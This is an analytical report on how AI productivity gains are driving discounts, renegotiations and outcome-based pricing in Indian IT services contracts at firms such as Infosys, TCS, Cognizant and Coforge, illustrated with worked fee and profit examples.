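Threatening to do the work in-house usually gives a client less leverage than threatening to switch vendors. At $85 an hour, roughly the cost of an American engineer, 200,000 hours would cost $17 million. AI would have to cut those hours by 73% for the client to match a vendor's fee of $4.6 million. The threat is more credible for small jobs that existing employees can take on with a coding agent, or for clients with their own engineers in India.

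Vendors disagree about how often clients take work in-house. Industry executives are losing some work entirely as customers use AI to do it themselves, according to Deccan Chronicle's *AI Reshapes India's IT Services Sector Contracts as Clients Demand More*, a Reuters report from August 2026. But Joshi told analysts in July that he had seen only one or two cases in which a client hesitated over a multi-year contract and asked whether to do the work in-house. He said this was not very different from what he had seen in more than 25 years in the industry.

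#### Idle staff and low bids

A vendor may accept a fee below its full cost if losing the contract would leave engineers with nothing to do. Suppose half of the $3 million cost would continue for a year after the client left. During that year, the vendor would be better off with any fee above $1.5 million than with no contract. Vendors are therefore tempted to bid low when demand is weak. Over a five-year contract, however, the same bid would lose money, because most of those engineers would otherwise have left or moved to other work.

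"It's a desperate market for the service providers," Jimit Arora, chief executive of the research and advisory firm Everest Group, told Reuters. He thinks the odds strongly favour clients.

### Why do clients ask for savings in advance?

Clients often want a lower price before the vendor has shown that it can do the work in fewer hours. One reason is that a contract's price stays in force longer than an AI model stays current. On Infosys' *Q1 FY27 Earnings Conference Call* (2026), Sanghrajka said that large deals still ran for three to five years on average. If AI starts saving 25% of the hours after the first year of a five-year contract, a client with a fixed annual fee of $6 million will pay $6 million more over the remaining four years than it would have paid by the hour. The client can avoid this only by negotiating the saving into the price when it signs.

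Under a fixed price, a client may never see how many hours the vendor works, and the vendor has little reason to disclose a drop. Clients therefore use outside evidence. Biswajit Maity, an analyst at Gartner, told The Week, an Indian magazine, that clients increasingly compare contract values with what AI could automate rather than with headcount. He said this had accelerated renegotiations, especially in managed IT services, where a vendor runs a client's systems continuously.

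Clients may bring up AI productivity for reasons that have little to do with the vendor's actual results. Salil Parekh, the chief executive of Infosys, said these discussions start when AI companies make progress or when people perceive that a certain benefit is possible. He said clients always bring up AI productivity at contract renewal and sometimes between renewals.

Many clients also need the savings to pay for their own AI projects. The brokerage Equirus found that most clients fund AI adoption through productivity gains instead of larger budgets, according to *IT Services Growth Soft on Delayed Client Spending* (2026). A client with a fixed technology budget has to reduce its existing bills before it can start a new project.

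Finally, clients ask for cost reductions early because vendors agree to them. DD Mishra, another Gartner analyst, told Outlook Business around September 2025 that providers used to keep much of the benefit of higher productivity, but that clients increasingly insisted on receiving it. As AI made these gains easier to achieve, clients began demanding the reductions at the start of a contract. The vendor then has to find the savings it has promised. Some contracts instead use gain-sharing, which splits savings after the parties measure them.

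### How large are the discounts?

Contract prices are usually confidential, so the available figures come from executives and analysts who talk to vendors and clients. The figures cover different dates and measure different things.

| Who supplied the figure | When | Figure | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jefferies, an investment bank | About September 2025 | 10–15% | Productivity benefits that vendors already shared with clients on application services |
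| Gartner | About September 2025 | 5–10% a year | Cost reductions that vendors commonly promised upfront in many service areas |
| Persistent Systems' chief executive | August 2026 | 25–30% | How much less clients wanted to pay for the same work |
| Nomura, a brokerage | December 2026 | 25–40% | AI-related savings for clients |
| Nomura | Before AI | 15–25% | Typical discounts at renewal |

Sandeep Kalra, Persistent's chief executive, was describing what clients demanded, and they may have received less. He told Reuters that they also expected faster delivery. Persistent has some reason to emphasise this pressure, since growing despite it makes the firm look stronger, but his figure is similar to Nomura's.

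Nomura's comparison, reported in webindia123's *AI-led price deflation to drag Indian IT revenue by 3-4% in FY27* (2026), shows that large discounts predate AI. At the midpoints of Nomura's two ranges, a $6 million contract would have been renewed at $4.8 million before AI and would now be renewed at $4.05 million. AI would account for only about $750,000 of the $1.95 million cut. The true share could be larger or smaller, because the two ranges may not describe the same kinds of contract.

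Gartner's 5–10% reduction applies every year, so over five years it lowers a fee by 23–41%, which is close to Nomura's 25–40%. The two firms may therefore be describing similar deals, with Gartner reporting each year's reduction and Nomura reporting the total. If so, their figures are weak evidence that discounts grew between 2025 and 2026.

Jefferies estimated that AI brought a 15% productivity benefit in application services and that vendors were passing on 10–15 points of it to clients, or two-thirds to all of the gain. This is consistent with Sanghrajka's "largely". Jefferies expected smaller benefits in infrastructure (5–10%) and consulting (5%), but about 35% over five years in business process work. Nomura found the steepest price reductions in application development, maintenance and infrastructure.

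#### Are these discounts larger than the savings?

Fee cuts of 25–40% are larger than the gains in finished software that researchers have measured, and larger than the 15% saved by halving the coding time in the 1,000-hour project. A vendor that cuts its fee this much must either have found savings that researchers have not measured or be paying for part of the discount in another way.

Some projects do save this much. Cognizant said it used AI to rebuild a transport management platform for the logistics firm Odyssey at a net saving of 37% over the conventional approach, according to webindia123's *AI may deepen pricing pressure on Indian IT services before new demand* (2026). But Cognizant chose this example, and nobody built the platform the conventional way for comparison. The saving on a rebuild is also weak evidence of what AI would save on routine maintenance of an old system.

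Vendors can also lower a bill without AI by moving work to India. At the rates in the first section, an hour of work costs the client $30 in India and $85 in the US. Infosys planned to reduce the share of work done at or near clients' offices by 0.75 to 1 percentage point in FY27, excluding acquisitions, and expected this to reduce revenue growth by a similar amount. Sanghrajka said the aim was to make the business less risky. An analyst who looked only at the smaller bills might attribute them to AI.

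The rest of the discount may come out of the vendor's profit, or the vendor may expect better tools to cover it. Outsiders will find it hard to tell which. Parekh said Infosys tracks price compression internally but does not publish it, and that like-for-like comparisons are difficult because the parties often change the scope of the work along with the price. For example, a vendor might accept a lower fee for maintenance if the client also gives it a modernisation project.

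#### Can prices rise while fees fall?

Sanghrajka told analysts in July that Infosys was still seeing a net increase in pricing, though a smaller one than it had expected. This and the reports of large discounts could both be true, because "pricing" can mean the hourly rate or the fee for a whole job, and Infosys did not define it on the call. If AI cuts the hours in the example contract by 25% and the hourly rate rises by 5%, to $31.50, the fee still falls by 21%, to $4.7 million. A shift towards specialised AI work, for which Infosys charges more, would also raise the average rate without protecting the fee for any existing job.

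Ashok Soota, chairman of the smaller vendor Happiest Minds, told The Week that his firm had seen no pricing pressure. He also said that it passes productivity savings on to customers, who respond by ordering more work. Its customers therefore pay less for the same work, but Soota denies that this hurts the business. For revenue to hold steady, customers would have to order 33% more work after a 25% price cut and 67% more after a 40% cut.

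Dev Chandrasekhar, a partner at the advisory firm Transcendum, told The Week that chief executives were privately acknowledging that the same scope of work brought in fewer dollars than a year earlier. He argued that the pressure had reached revenue before margins because vendors keep productivity gains at first and start passing them on when contracts come up for renewal. In the fixed-price example, too, the vendor's profit rises before the fee falls.

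### Aggressive bids

Joshi complained on the July call that competitors were "doing irrational things". Asked for examples, he said some were assuming productivity benefits of 70% to 80% in deals lasting five to seven years. He said such benefits were "not visible today without very significant process or system changes by the client", and that Tech Mahindra would hold back from these deals.

His second example was infrastructure contracts, in which some competitors were guaranteeing clients' prices for three to five years while memory and chip prices were rising sharply. At the 20% annual inflation he mentioned, equipment would cost 73% more after three years and about two and a half times as much after five. He said Tech Mahindra was not willing to offer such guarantees.

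Joshi did not name the competitors, and he has an interest in presenting lost deals as bad ones, but a simple calculation shows why he might be right. Suppose a vendor wins the $6 million contract by promising to cut the fee in equal steps to 70% below the original in year five. The table shows its profit if the hours needed also fall in equal steps, by a total of either 25% or 50%.

| Year | Fee | Profit if hours fall 25% by year five | Profit if hours fall 50% by year five |
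|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $5.16m | $1.36m | $1.56m |
| 2 | $4.32m | $0.72m | $1.12m |
| 3 | $3.48m | $0.08m | $0.68m |
| 4 | $2.64m | −$0.56m | $0.24m |
| 5 | $1.80m | −$1.20m | −$0.20m |
| Total | $17.40m | $0.40m | $3.40m |

The vendor needs to cut hours by 55% to break even in year five. Over the whole term, it makes money whether hours fall by 25% or by 50%, but only because the contract was so profitable at the start. If each hour cost the vendor $25, it would lose $3.85 million with the 25% cut and about $100,000 with the 50% cut.

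The table shows a profit in the early years, so a bad bid could look good until the third or fourth year. This makes it hard to judge from current results whether vendors are pricing sensibly.

Such a bid is also a forecast of what AI will be able to do in 2031, and it could be right. A vendor that expects agents to take over most testing and maintenance may reasonably promise more than it can deliver today. But the vendor also needs the client to change its processes and systems, as Joshi pointed out, and cannot force it to. The promise is also smaller if the 70% means a rise in output per hour, since hours would then need to fall by only 41%.

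Tech Mahindra also makes large promises. Its chief operating officer, Atul Soneja, described a recent telecoms contract that aims to reduce the effort of handling incidents by about 40%. The target applies to one type of work, though, and the firm already had close to 30 AI and automation tools running on the programme.

### Refused deals

Infosys told analysts in July that it had also decided not to pursue certain deals with a large European manufacturing client because they did not make commercial sense. It expected this decision and lower spending by the client to reduce FY27 revenue growth by slightly over one percentage point, or about $200 million based on the previous year's revenue.

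Sanghrajka told an analyst that this decision had nothing to do with the client's behaviour on AI, although the Reuters report could suggest otherwise by mentioning it alongside Joshi's complaint about AI productivity promises. He said the same of another client's decision to terminate a project. These cases show that Infosys will give up revenue to protect its returns, but they are poor evidence that AI discounts have become too large to accept.

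Sanghrajka made the connection to AI separately, in an answer about clients that move work from several vendors to one. He said Infosys would compete aggressively for this work but would not accept "uneconomic productivity assumptions". These consolidation deals made up 20% of the value of Infosys's large contracts that quarter. He said their margins were very healthy, even compared with the company's other large deals, although Parekh said productivity benefits were always part of the negotiation. A vendor can sometimes accept a lower price for each piece of work if it gets more of the client's work in return.

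A vendor can refuse a deal most easily when it has other work for its engineers. A vendor whose engineers would otherwise be idle may accept a price that Infosys would reject, and the client can then use that offer in its next negotiation.

### Are the cuts slowing?

Nomura argued on 1 December 2026 that price reductions may soon slow because a large part of the industry's business has already gone through one round of them. Its industry conversations and comments from TCS, Infosys and Cognizant suggested that AI deflation was no longer accelerating. It expects the effect on revenue to start easing within two to three quarters. Two weeks earlier, another brokerage, Systematix, had found that AI-related pricing pressure was broadly stable in the September quarter, though it warned that this pressure could intensify as models become more efficient.

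The argument holds if AI reduces the cost of existing work only once. A vendor might have four of the $6 million contracts, with one up for renewal each year. If each client wins a 25% cut, yearly revenue falls from $24 million to $18 million over four years. The first contract comes up again in the fifth year. If the work takes as many hours as it did at the last renewal and the client gets no further discount, revenue stops falling.

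If the client wins another 25% cut, revenue falls by 6.3% that year, the same rate as in the first year of the cuts. With a 10% cut, it falls by 2.5%. The second cut is unlikely to be zero, because according to Nomura, clients were getting 15–25% at renewal before AI. If cuts returned to that range, fees for existing work would fall more slowly, but they would still fall.

It is also uncertain how much of the business has gone through the first round of repricing. Assuming that contracts renew at an even rate and that AI discounts became common at the start of 2025, about two-thirds of three-year contracts, half of four-year contracts and 40% of five-year contracts would have renewed by the end of 2026. Renegotiations between renewals would raise the share that has been repriced. When an analyst asked Infosys how much of its contracted work had been repriced, the company declined to say.

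Early discounts may also have been smaller. Jefferies put the benefit that vendors shared on application services at 10–15% in 2025, well below the 25–30% that Persistent's clients wanted a year later. A client that accepted 10% in 2025 can point to the newer deals and ask for more. Where a vendor has promised a cut of 5–10% every year, the fee will keep falling until the end of the term without renegotiation.

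Reuters reported that uncertainty about AI was making contracts shorter, which would give clients more frequent chances to renegotiate. *Infosys Q2 Earnings* (Gandharv, 2026), however, reported two much longer contracts, a seven-year deal worth over $2 billion and a ten-year agreement with the shoe company Crocs. These could protect Infosys from repeated price cuts or commit it to years of promised savings, but the announcements did not include enough detail about pricing to tell which. Infosys also signed a $1 billion renewal that quarter, again without a published discount.

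Infosys' latest results give little sign that the pressure on fees will end soon. In October it lowered its forecast for FY27 revenue growth from 1.5–3% to 1–2% (Dhruvaraj, 2026, *Infosys cuts FY27 revenue growth guidance to 1-2%, Q2 profit rises 6%*). Parekh said AI was adding to growth but also compressing prices, and Sanghrajka said competition and higher productivity demands were adding to the pressure (EconoTimes, 2026, *Infosys Cuts FY27 Revenue Growth Forecast to 1%-2% as Pricing Pressure Persists*). Infosys also cited weak volumes, and Parekh mentioned wars, interest rates and tariffs, so discounts explain only part of the lower forecast. Nomura could still be right that price cuts have stopped accelerating, since even a steady rate of cuts reduces revenue every year.

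The next round of cuts will probably be smaller if AI still mainly speeds up coding. In the 1,000-hour project, halving the coding time again would save only half as many hours as the first halving. But if agents also take over much of the testing, review and requirements work, the second round could save more hours than the first, and clients would have good reason to ask for another large discount.

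## How do outcome-based contracts work?

In an outcome-based contract, the fee depends on results, so a client and a vendor can sign one even if they disagree about how much work AI will save. But vendors use the term loosely. At least one applies it to monthly subscriptions to teams of people and AI agents, and fees that depend on a client's business results appear to be rare.

### Ways to charge for the same work

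The table prices a year's work on the insurer's claims system from the previous section in seven ways. All the figures are illustrative.

| Pricing | Fee | What the parties measure | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time and materials | Hours × hourly rate | Hours worked | 200,000 × $30 = $6m |
| Fixed price | Agreed sum | Whether the vendor delivered the agreed work | $6m |
| Per transaction | Units × price per unit | Support tickets, claims or invoices handled | 60,000 tickets × $100 = $6m |
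| Gain-sharing | Baseline fee − client's share × saving | Cost compared with the baseline | $6m − 50% × $1.5m = $5.25m |
| Business result | Base fee + payment for each unit of improvement | For example, days taken to settle a claim | $5m + 5 days × $200,000 = $6m |
| AI agent subscription | Teams × monthly price × 12 | Capacity the client has reserved | 20 × $25,000 × 12 = $6m |
| AI usage | Human hours × rate + AI tokens × price per token | Hours worked and tokens used | 150,000 × $30 + 40 billion × $5 per million = $4.7m |

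Under a fixed price, the fee doesn't depend on the hours worked, but the client pays for delivery whether or not the software helps its business. *How Will Advanced AI Impact Pricing, Labor Practices and Client Expectations?*, an analysis by the technology research firm TBR, describes fixed prices as a possible bridge to outcome-based pricing. This makes sense because a vendor that can predict its costs well enough to quote a fixed price is already partly prepared to promise a result.

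With a fee per transaction, the client pays for output. This suits work made up of many similar tasks, such as processing health insurance claims. In 2025, Cognizant earned 19% of its health-care revenue from fees based on transactions or volume, but only 3% of its financial services revenue, according to *Disaggregation of Revenues*, a breakdown from its annual filing.

These fees can discourage a vendor from removing the need for the work. On its July 2026 results call, TCS described a large retailer where 70 AI agents help run the computer systems and incidents have fallen by 80% (*Transcript for Earnings Conference Call*, 2026). TCS did not say how the retailer pays, but at a constant price per incident, its bill would also have fallen by 80%. A vendor on such a contract would profit from handling incidents faster but lose revenue by preventing them.

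Vendors earn gain-sharing payments by lowering a cost, and fees for business results by improving something the client cares about directly. TCS told analysts it had begun signing contracts that commit it to delivering a business outcome within a fixed period.

The two newest kinds of pricing are again based on inputs. A token is a short piece of text, often part of a word, that an AI model reads or writes, and AI companies commonly charge by the token. Cognizant now offers clients pricing based on token usage, a tool for estimating the cost of AI agents, and rate cards that combine human staff with "digital labour", according to *45% Cognizant's BPO Contracts Are Now Outcome-Based Projects* (Ghosh, 2026). The investment bank Avendus also lists token-based and usage-driven pricing among the industry's new commercial models. A fee per token resembles an hourly rate because the client would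 pay more for less efficient work. An agent that reads the same files ten times uses more tokens than one that reads them once.

Subscriptions have a similar weakness. Coforge (2026) told analysts that clients pay monthly for its "Mod Squads", teams of people and AI agents. Clients can change the mix, choosing from about 130 agents. Coforge counts these subscriptions as outcome-based, but the client is buying capacity. The pseudonymous investor finstor85 points out in *Outcome-Based Pricing* that this replaces the hour as the unit of sale without tying the fee to any result.

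### Setting up a contract

Suppose an insurer wants to pay its vendor for helping it settle claims faster. The two sides first need a baseline, such as the past year's average of 20 days per claim. They also need a rule for adjusting it, because a severe storm could bring in thousands of complicated claims and raise the average even if the vendor did everything well. The contract might therefore compare only claims of the same type.

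The same problem arises when the baseline is a cost. Suppose AI cuts the effort for each task by 25%, but the insurer adds new products and needs 10% more work on its system. That work would have cost $6.6 million at the old efficiency and now costs $4.95million, so the true saving is $1.65 million. If the contract kept the old baseline of $6 million, the measured saving would be $1.05 million, and the vendor would lose credit for more than a third of the true saving.

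The parties then choose what to measure. Mahapatra, the Forrester analyst, told Outlook Business that the difficulty has been defining "value", which could mean 10% more sales, 20% more customer interactions or 5% higher profits. A vendor also needs to know the client's systems well before it can safely promise any of these. He thinks AI makes this easier, because it can analyse a client's software and infrastructure and show where improvements are possible.

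Vendors have more control over operational measures, such as how long a task takes, than over the client's sales. In July, Coforge described a Latin American bank that aims to deliver 30–50% more software work and an investment services firm whose delivery times had fallen by 80%. It did not say whether either client's fee depended on these figures. finstor85 notes that almost all of Coforge's examples are operational, and argues that contracts based on revenue or similar results are the rarest because the vendor's contribution is hard to show. Operational targets are easier for the vendor to accept but worth less to the client, since a bank can deliver 30% more software changes without earning more money.

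Next come the targets, the payment for meeting them and usually some limits. In the insurer's contract, the yearly fee could be

fee = $5m + $200,000 × min(5, max(0, 20 − D)),

where D is the average number of days to settle a claim. The vendor receives $5 million if nothing improves, $5.4 million if the average falls to 18 days, and $6 million at 15 days or fewer. The minimum fee covers the vendor's costs of $4 million, and the cap lets the client set a budget.

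A cap also removes the vendor's reward for improving beyond it. TCS said seven AI agents working alongside human examiners had cut claim settlement time by 40% for a specialist insurer. The same improvement here would bring the average down to 12 days, but the vendor would earn nothing for the last three days of that reduction. If both sides expect such large gains, they could set a higher cap with a smaller payment per day.

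The contract also has to state which records will be used to measure results and who can inspect them. In this case, the insurer's system records when claims arrive and close, so the vendor would want access to that data or an independent check. The insurer would want a second test, such as a limit on wrongly paid claims, because the vendor could otherwise earn its bonus by making the system approve claims too readily.

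Managed services contracts have used agreed baselines and performance targets for twenty years, according to finstor85. These targets might require the vendor to answer urgent calls within 15 minutes or keep a system available 99.9% of the time. An outcome-based contract ties more of the fee to such targets.

### Splitting the savings

In the example contract, AI saves hours worth $1.5 million a year at the rate the client pays. If the two sides split this saving equally, the fee falls from $6 million to $5.25 million.

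| | Fee | Profit if freed staff move to other paid work | Profit if freed staff sit idle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor keeps the whole saving | $6.0m | $3.0m | $2.0m |
| Equal split | $5.25m | $2.25m | $1.25m |
| Client receives the whole saving | $4.5m | $1.5m | $0.5m |

The equal split leaves both sides better off than before AI, when the fee was $6 million and the vendor's profit was $2 million, but only if the vendor finds other work for the freed engineers. The profit in the table excludes anything they earn from that work.

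More generally, each saved hour lowers the vendor's cost by its hourly cost, k, and lowers the fee by the client's share, c, of the hourly rate, r. The vendor's profit on the contract therefore rises only if

c < k / r.

If an hour costs the vendor $20 and is billed at $30, the vendor gains as long as the client's share is below 67%. At a cost of $25, the limit rises to 83%, because a vendor with a thinner margin loses less profit on each hour it no longer bills and can give the client a larger share. If the freed staff stay on the contract's payroll with nothing to do, k is effectively zero and the vendor loses money under any split.

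The contract needs to define the saving as well as each side's share of it. If the saving includes only the $1 million drop in the vendor's costs, an equal split leaves a fee of $5.5 million instead of $5.25 million.

An equal split is attractive to the client mainly between renewals, when a fixed fee would otherwise stay at $6 million. At renewal, competition could lower the fee further, as it did in the earlier example, where both vendors used AI and the fee fell to $4.6 million. A client that agrees to gain-sharing at renewal may therefore give up a larger discount, unless it doubts that any vendor will deliver the savings.

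#### Cognizant and Daimler Truck

Cognizant has reportedly signed a contract of this kind with the German truck maker Daimler Truck. In February 2026, Cognizant (2026) announced a multi-year deal to use AI and automation in workplace services across Daimler Truck's factories and offices. The announcement gave no price and did not mention shared savings.

Unnamed people familiar with the deal told Reuters that it splits AI-related cost savings between vendor and client, according to the August report in Deccan Chronicle. Cognizant declined to comment on specific contracts, and Daimler Truck did not respond. The report did not give each side's share or the baseline for measuring savings, so it is unclear whether the split resembles the equal one above.

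If the contract covers only savings from AI, Cognizant and its client have to separate those from other savings. Suppose the yearly cost of running an IT help desk falls by $2 million, of which $500,000 comes from moving some of the work to India. They would subtract the $500,000 and split the remaining $1.5 million. The two savings are harder to separate if Cognizant introduces AI and moves the work at the same time.

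### When does the vendor get paid?

Many results can be measured only once a new system is in use, which may be more than a year after the vendor starts paying engineers to build it. According to finstor85, vendors and clients handle this gap in three ways. The client may pay for the building work as usual and tie only the fee for later running the system to results. It may pay during the project for early signs of success, such as test results, although these measure quality more than benefit. Or it may hold back part of the fee, commonly 15–20%, until the results have been measured.

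On a $6 million contract, the third method would delay payment of $900,000 to $1.2 million. The client would pay the other 80–85% regardless of the result. finstor85 gives no data for the 15–20% range, but the account helps explain how a contract can be called outcome-based when most of its fee is conventional.

Some contracts delay much more of the payment. Coforge said it sometimes modernises old software for only part of what it would normally charge for the effort. If the project succeeds, it makes what its chief executive, Sudhir Singh, called "supernormal" profits.

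finstor85 illustrates this with invented numbers. A project that once took 100 people 18 months cost the vendor $11 million and the client $15 million. With AI, 30 people can do it for $4 million. The client pays $6 million during the work and another $7 million if the new system succeeds, so it saves $2 million and the vendor's gross margin (before general overheads) rises from 27% to 69%.

In this example, the vendor takes less risk than it may seem. Even if the project fails and the client withholds the $7 million, the first $6 million covers the vendor's cost, which could rise by half before the vendor lost money. The client receives less than a third of the $7 million saving. A rival with similar tools could charge much less and still make a good profit, so margins like these would probably last only while few vendors could do the work.

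#### HCLTech and E.ON

The longest reported delay is in HCLTech's contract with the German energy company E.ON. In June 2025, HCLTech (2025) announced a multi-year agreement to build a new private cloud for E.ON and manage its cloud services and networks worldwide. The announcement described HCLTech as an existing strategic partner, so HCLTech probably knew E.ON's systems well. It gave no payment terms.

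Deccan Chronicle reported that two unnamed people familiar with the agreement had told Reuters that HCLTech would receive no payment in the first year. They said payments from the second year would depend on efficiency gains and specific business outcomes. E.ON declined to comment and HCLTech did not respond.

The $6 million example can show what such terms would require. Suppose the contract runs for five years, with no fee in the first year and the same fee in each of the other four. The vendor's costs are $4 million in the first year, then either fall to $3 million a year because of AI or stay at $4 million. These figures are illustrations, not estimates for E.ON.

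| | Costs fall after year one | Costs never fall |
|---|---|---|
| Cost in year one | $4m | $4m |
| Cost in years two to five | $12m | $16m |
| Total cost | $16m | $20m |
| Fee needed in each paid year to break even | $4m | $5m |

A vendor that agreed to $4 million a year because it expected AI to cut its costs would lose $4 million over the contract if the costs never fell. It would also have to finance the first year. At 8% interest, it would need a fee of about $4.2 million a year to break even if costs did fall.

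A free year can cost the vendor no more than an ordinary discount. If the client paid the original $6 million in each of the other four years, it would save 20% over the whole contract, which is within the 15–25% range that Nomura gives for discounts before AI. If the vendor instead charged about $5.6 million in each paid year, it would collect the same total as it would from a 25% discount spread over all five years. The reported E.ON terms are unusual because the later payments also depend on results.

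Smaller versions of this delay may be common. On the TCS call, Krithivasan said the firm could offer clients "front loaded" productivity commitments and balance them out over the project's term. The client gets a lower price early, and the vendor recovers the cost as its own productivity improves.

### How common are outcome-based contracts?

Outcome-based contracts still bring in a small part of the industry's revenue. Business Standard's *As AI changes pricing, IT firms see uptick in outcome-based deals* (2026) reported in August that vendors were seeing a "small uptick", but almost all revenue still came from hourly and fixed-price work. It also said outcome-based pricing suits small, short AI projects with results the client can measure. Most vendors do not publish a breakdown of revenue by pricing model, and the few that have given figures counted different things.

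#### TCS's 80%

The highest figure comes from TCS. Krithivasan told Reuters that about 80% of its contracts for finance, human resources and other business services were based on outcome performance measures, according to Deccan Chronicle. An unnamed person said this was double the share in late 2023. TCS did not respond to a request for comment.

The 80% figure covers contracts in one segment of TCS's business, not the whole company. If such a segment brought in 15% of a vendor's revenue (an illustrative figure) and its contracts were all the same size, those with outcome measures would account for 12% of the company's revenue. Even that would overstate the amount that depends on results, because it includes the full value of every such contract, even if only 5% of the fee is at stake.

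The figure may also include ordinary fees per transaction. Aarthi Subramanian, TCS's chief operating officer, told analysts in July that this type of work "has always been transaction-based", with very little hourly billing. She said both transaction-based and outcome-based commitments were increasing. If TCS counts fees per transaction as outcomes, the share should have been high long before 2023, which makes the reported doubling hard to explain. TCS may have added performance targets to contracts that still pay per transaction.

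Subramanian also used the word "outcomes" for hourly work, saying that under time and materials, a vendor still takes "accountability for delivering the outcomes". By that standard, almost any contract could be called outcome-based, so an executive's remark that such deals are increasing is weak evidence unless the executive defines the term.

#### Cognizant, Coforge and Infosys

Ghosh reported in July that nearly 45% of Cognizant's new business process contracts are outcome-based. This figure covers only new contracts in one line of business, and older contracts keep their terms until they end. Ghosh lists transaction volumes among the measures used in outcome-based pricing, so the 45% probably includes some contracts that charge per transaction.

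Singh said that 6–7% of Coforge's total revenue came from outcome-based contracts, or about $36–41 million in the June quarter. That figure includes the monthly subscriptions, so the share that depends on results is lower, but Coforge has not said by how much.

Infosys, by contrast, had not seen a significant increase in outcome-based deals, although clients were more interested in discussing them (Malik, 2026, *Indian IT firms see uptick in outcome-based deals driven by AI*).

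| Firm | Reported share | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| TCS | About 80% | Contracts in its business services segment |
| Cognizant | Nearly 45% | New business process contracts |
| Coforge | 6–7% | Revenue of the whole company, including subscriptions |
| Infosys | No figure | No significant increase seen |

The large shares all come from back-office work, which is the easiest kind to count. Processing an invoice has a clear beginning and end, and a client needs thousands processed, whereas a new banking system is a single large project that changes along the way. The two highest figures provide little information about software development or maintenance, where vendors earn most of their money.

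#### Evidence from revenue

Cognizant's annual figures are more consistent, although they have no separate category for outcome-based contracts. They show a shift from hourly billing to fixed prices, but no increase in the share of fees charged per transaction.

| Share of Cognizant's revenue | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time and materials | 45.9% | 45.2% | 43.3% |
| Fixed price | 44.8% | 45.7% | 47.4% |
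| Transaction or volume-based | 9.3% | 9.0% | 9.2% |

Cognizant told investors that fixed-price and transaction-based work now made up more than half of its revenue. Most of that was fixed-price work, so the figure does not show that clients were paying for results. Fixed-price work also accounted for about three-quarters of the company's revenue growth between 2023 and 2025.

*Disaggregation of Revenues* reports that Cognizant recorded only immaterial revenue in 2025 for obligations it had fully or partly met in earlier years. A success fee that depends on an uncertain result and arrives long after the work would often be included in that revenue. This suggests that large delayed fees were rare at Cognizant in 2025, but it does not rule them out, since a vendor can record a later payment in advance if it is confident of receiving it. These figures also predate the Daimler Truck deal and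 many of the contracts behind the 45%.

On Coforge's July call, an analyst noted that the share of hourly work had risen slightly over the past few quarters, even though clients were said to want outcomes. Singh did not explain the rise. finstor85 suggests that Coforge bills conventionally while it builds new projects and will earn fees tied to results only once the systems are running. If so, the outcome-based share should grow over the next few years. Coforge also acquired the engineering firm Encora and began including its revenue in May 2026. If Encora bills a larger share of its work by the hour than Coforge does, that could explain part of the latest quarter's rise, but not the earlier ones.

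These figures suggest that fees tied to a client's business results make up no more than a few percent of revenue at most large vendors. This estimate is rough because Coforge is the only one of these firms that has published a share for the whole company, and its figure includes other kinds of pricing.

### Why did demand also rise in earlier downturns?

Clients asked for outcome-based contracts long before generative AI. Amrinder Singh, who runs Hexaware's business in Europe and much of Asia, told Outlook Business in 2025 that demand for them rises whenever the industry weakens. He counted at least three or four such periods, including the global financial crisis and the pandemic.

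When budgets are tight, a client may not have the money to pay for a new project up front. Gain-sharing or a delayed fee lets it pay out of what the project saves. A manager can also defend the spending more easily if the company pays less when the project fails. In a boom, clients care more about starting projects quickly, which favours hourly contracts.

Vendors are also more willing to accept these terms when work is scarce, for the same reason that they bid low. A contract with no fee in the first year adds little to the immediate costs of a vendor with idle engineers, but a busy vendor would have to give up a year's revenue from other clients to take it on.

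Weak demand may therefore explain part of the current interest in outcome-based contracts, which makes it hard to know how much is due to AI. Outlook Business wrote during a period of uncertainty over US tariffs and tight limits on optional technology spending. Outcome-based contracts should keep spreading after budgets recover if AI is the main cause, but clients and vendors will probably return to simpler terms if it is the weak market.

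Singh expects AI to accelerate the move to outcome-based pricing, but he also said that automation and cloud computing had pushed the industry towards outcomes in the past. Neither ended conventional pricing. Hourly and fixed-price work still brought in 91% of Cognizant's revenue in 2023. AI could have a more lasting effect if it lowers vendors' costs enough for them to promise savings and still make a profit, or if it makes results easier to predict, as Mahapatra expects.

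## Who carries the risk when payment depends on results?

Software projects often take longer than planned, and some never bring the benefit the client hoped for. Hourly billing leaves both risks with the client. A fixed price moves the cost of overruns to the vendor, and a results-based fee can also make the vendor pay if the client's business doesn't improve. A vendor that carries more risk gains more from working efficiently, but its income also depends more on events it cannot control.

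### Incentives and risk

Suppose an insurer orders a new claims system that should take 100,000 hours to build. Each hour costs the vendor $20, and the planned fee is $3 million, or $30 an hour. The table compares three contracts. In the results-based contract, half of the fee depends on whether the system improves the insurer's business.

| | Project goes to plan | Work takes 30% more hours | System brings no benefit |
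|---|---|---|---|
| Time and materials: client pays | $3.0m | $3.9m | $3.0m |
| Time and materials: vendor's profit | $1.0m | $1.3m | $1.0m |
| Fixed price: client pays | $3.0m | $3.0m | $3.0m |
| Fixed price: vendor's profit | $1.0m | $0.4m | $1.0m |
| Results-based: client pays | $3.0m | $3.0m | $1.5m |
| Results-based: vendor's profit | $1.0m | $0.4m | −$0.5m |

Under hourly billing, the vendor earns $300,000 more if the project overruns, so it has little reason to save hours. It may even prolong the project by adding features and rework, as Gopal and Koka point out in *The Asymmetric Benefits of Relational Governance*, a study of Indian software projects.

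A vendor will want compensation for taking on risk. If the system has an 80% chance of success, a success payment of $1.5 million is worth $1.2 million on average. The vendor would need a success payment of $1.875 million to earn the same average income as before, bringing the client's total payment for a successful project to $3.375 million. A cautious vendor would ask for more, because it could still lose money if the project failed.

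In a standard economic model, the best share of any extra benefit to pay the vendor is

b = 1 / (1 + r × c × σ²),

where σ² is the variance in the result that the vendor cannot control, r is how strongly the vendor dislikes risk, and c is how steeply its costs rise as it tries harder. If r × c × σ² equals 1, the vendor should receive half of the extra benefit. If the uncontrolled swings in the result double in size, σ² quadruples and the vendor's share should fall to 20%.

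A large vendor can accept more risk than a small one because it can spread that risk over many contracts. This works only if the contracts fail for separate reasons. If a vendor promises 50 clients savings that depend on AI agents improving by 2028, and the agents don't improve enough, it will miss all 50 targets.

The client also keeps some risk under every contract. If a faulty claims system drives away customers, withholding $1.5 million from the vendor may cover only a small part of the insurer's loss.

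### Gaps and measurement disputes

No contract can list everything that might happen during a software project. Gopal and Koka argue that clients and vendors struggle to set cost and quality targets in advance and to measure the results accurately afterwards. When something unexpected happens, they have to interpret the contract or renegotiate it.

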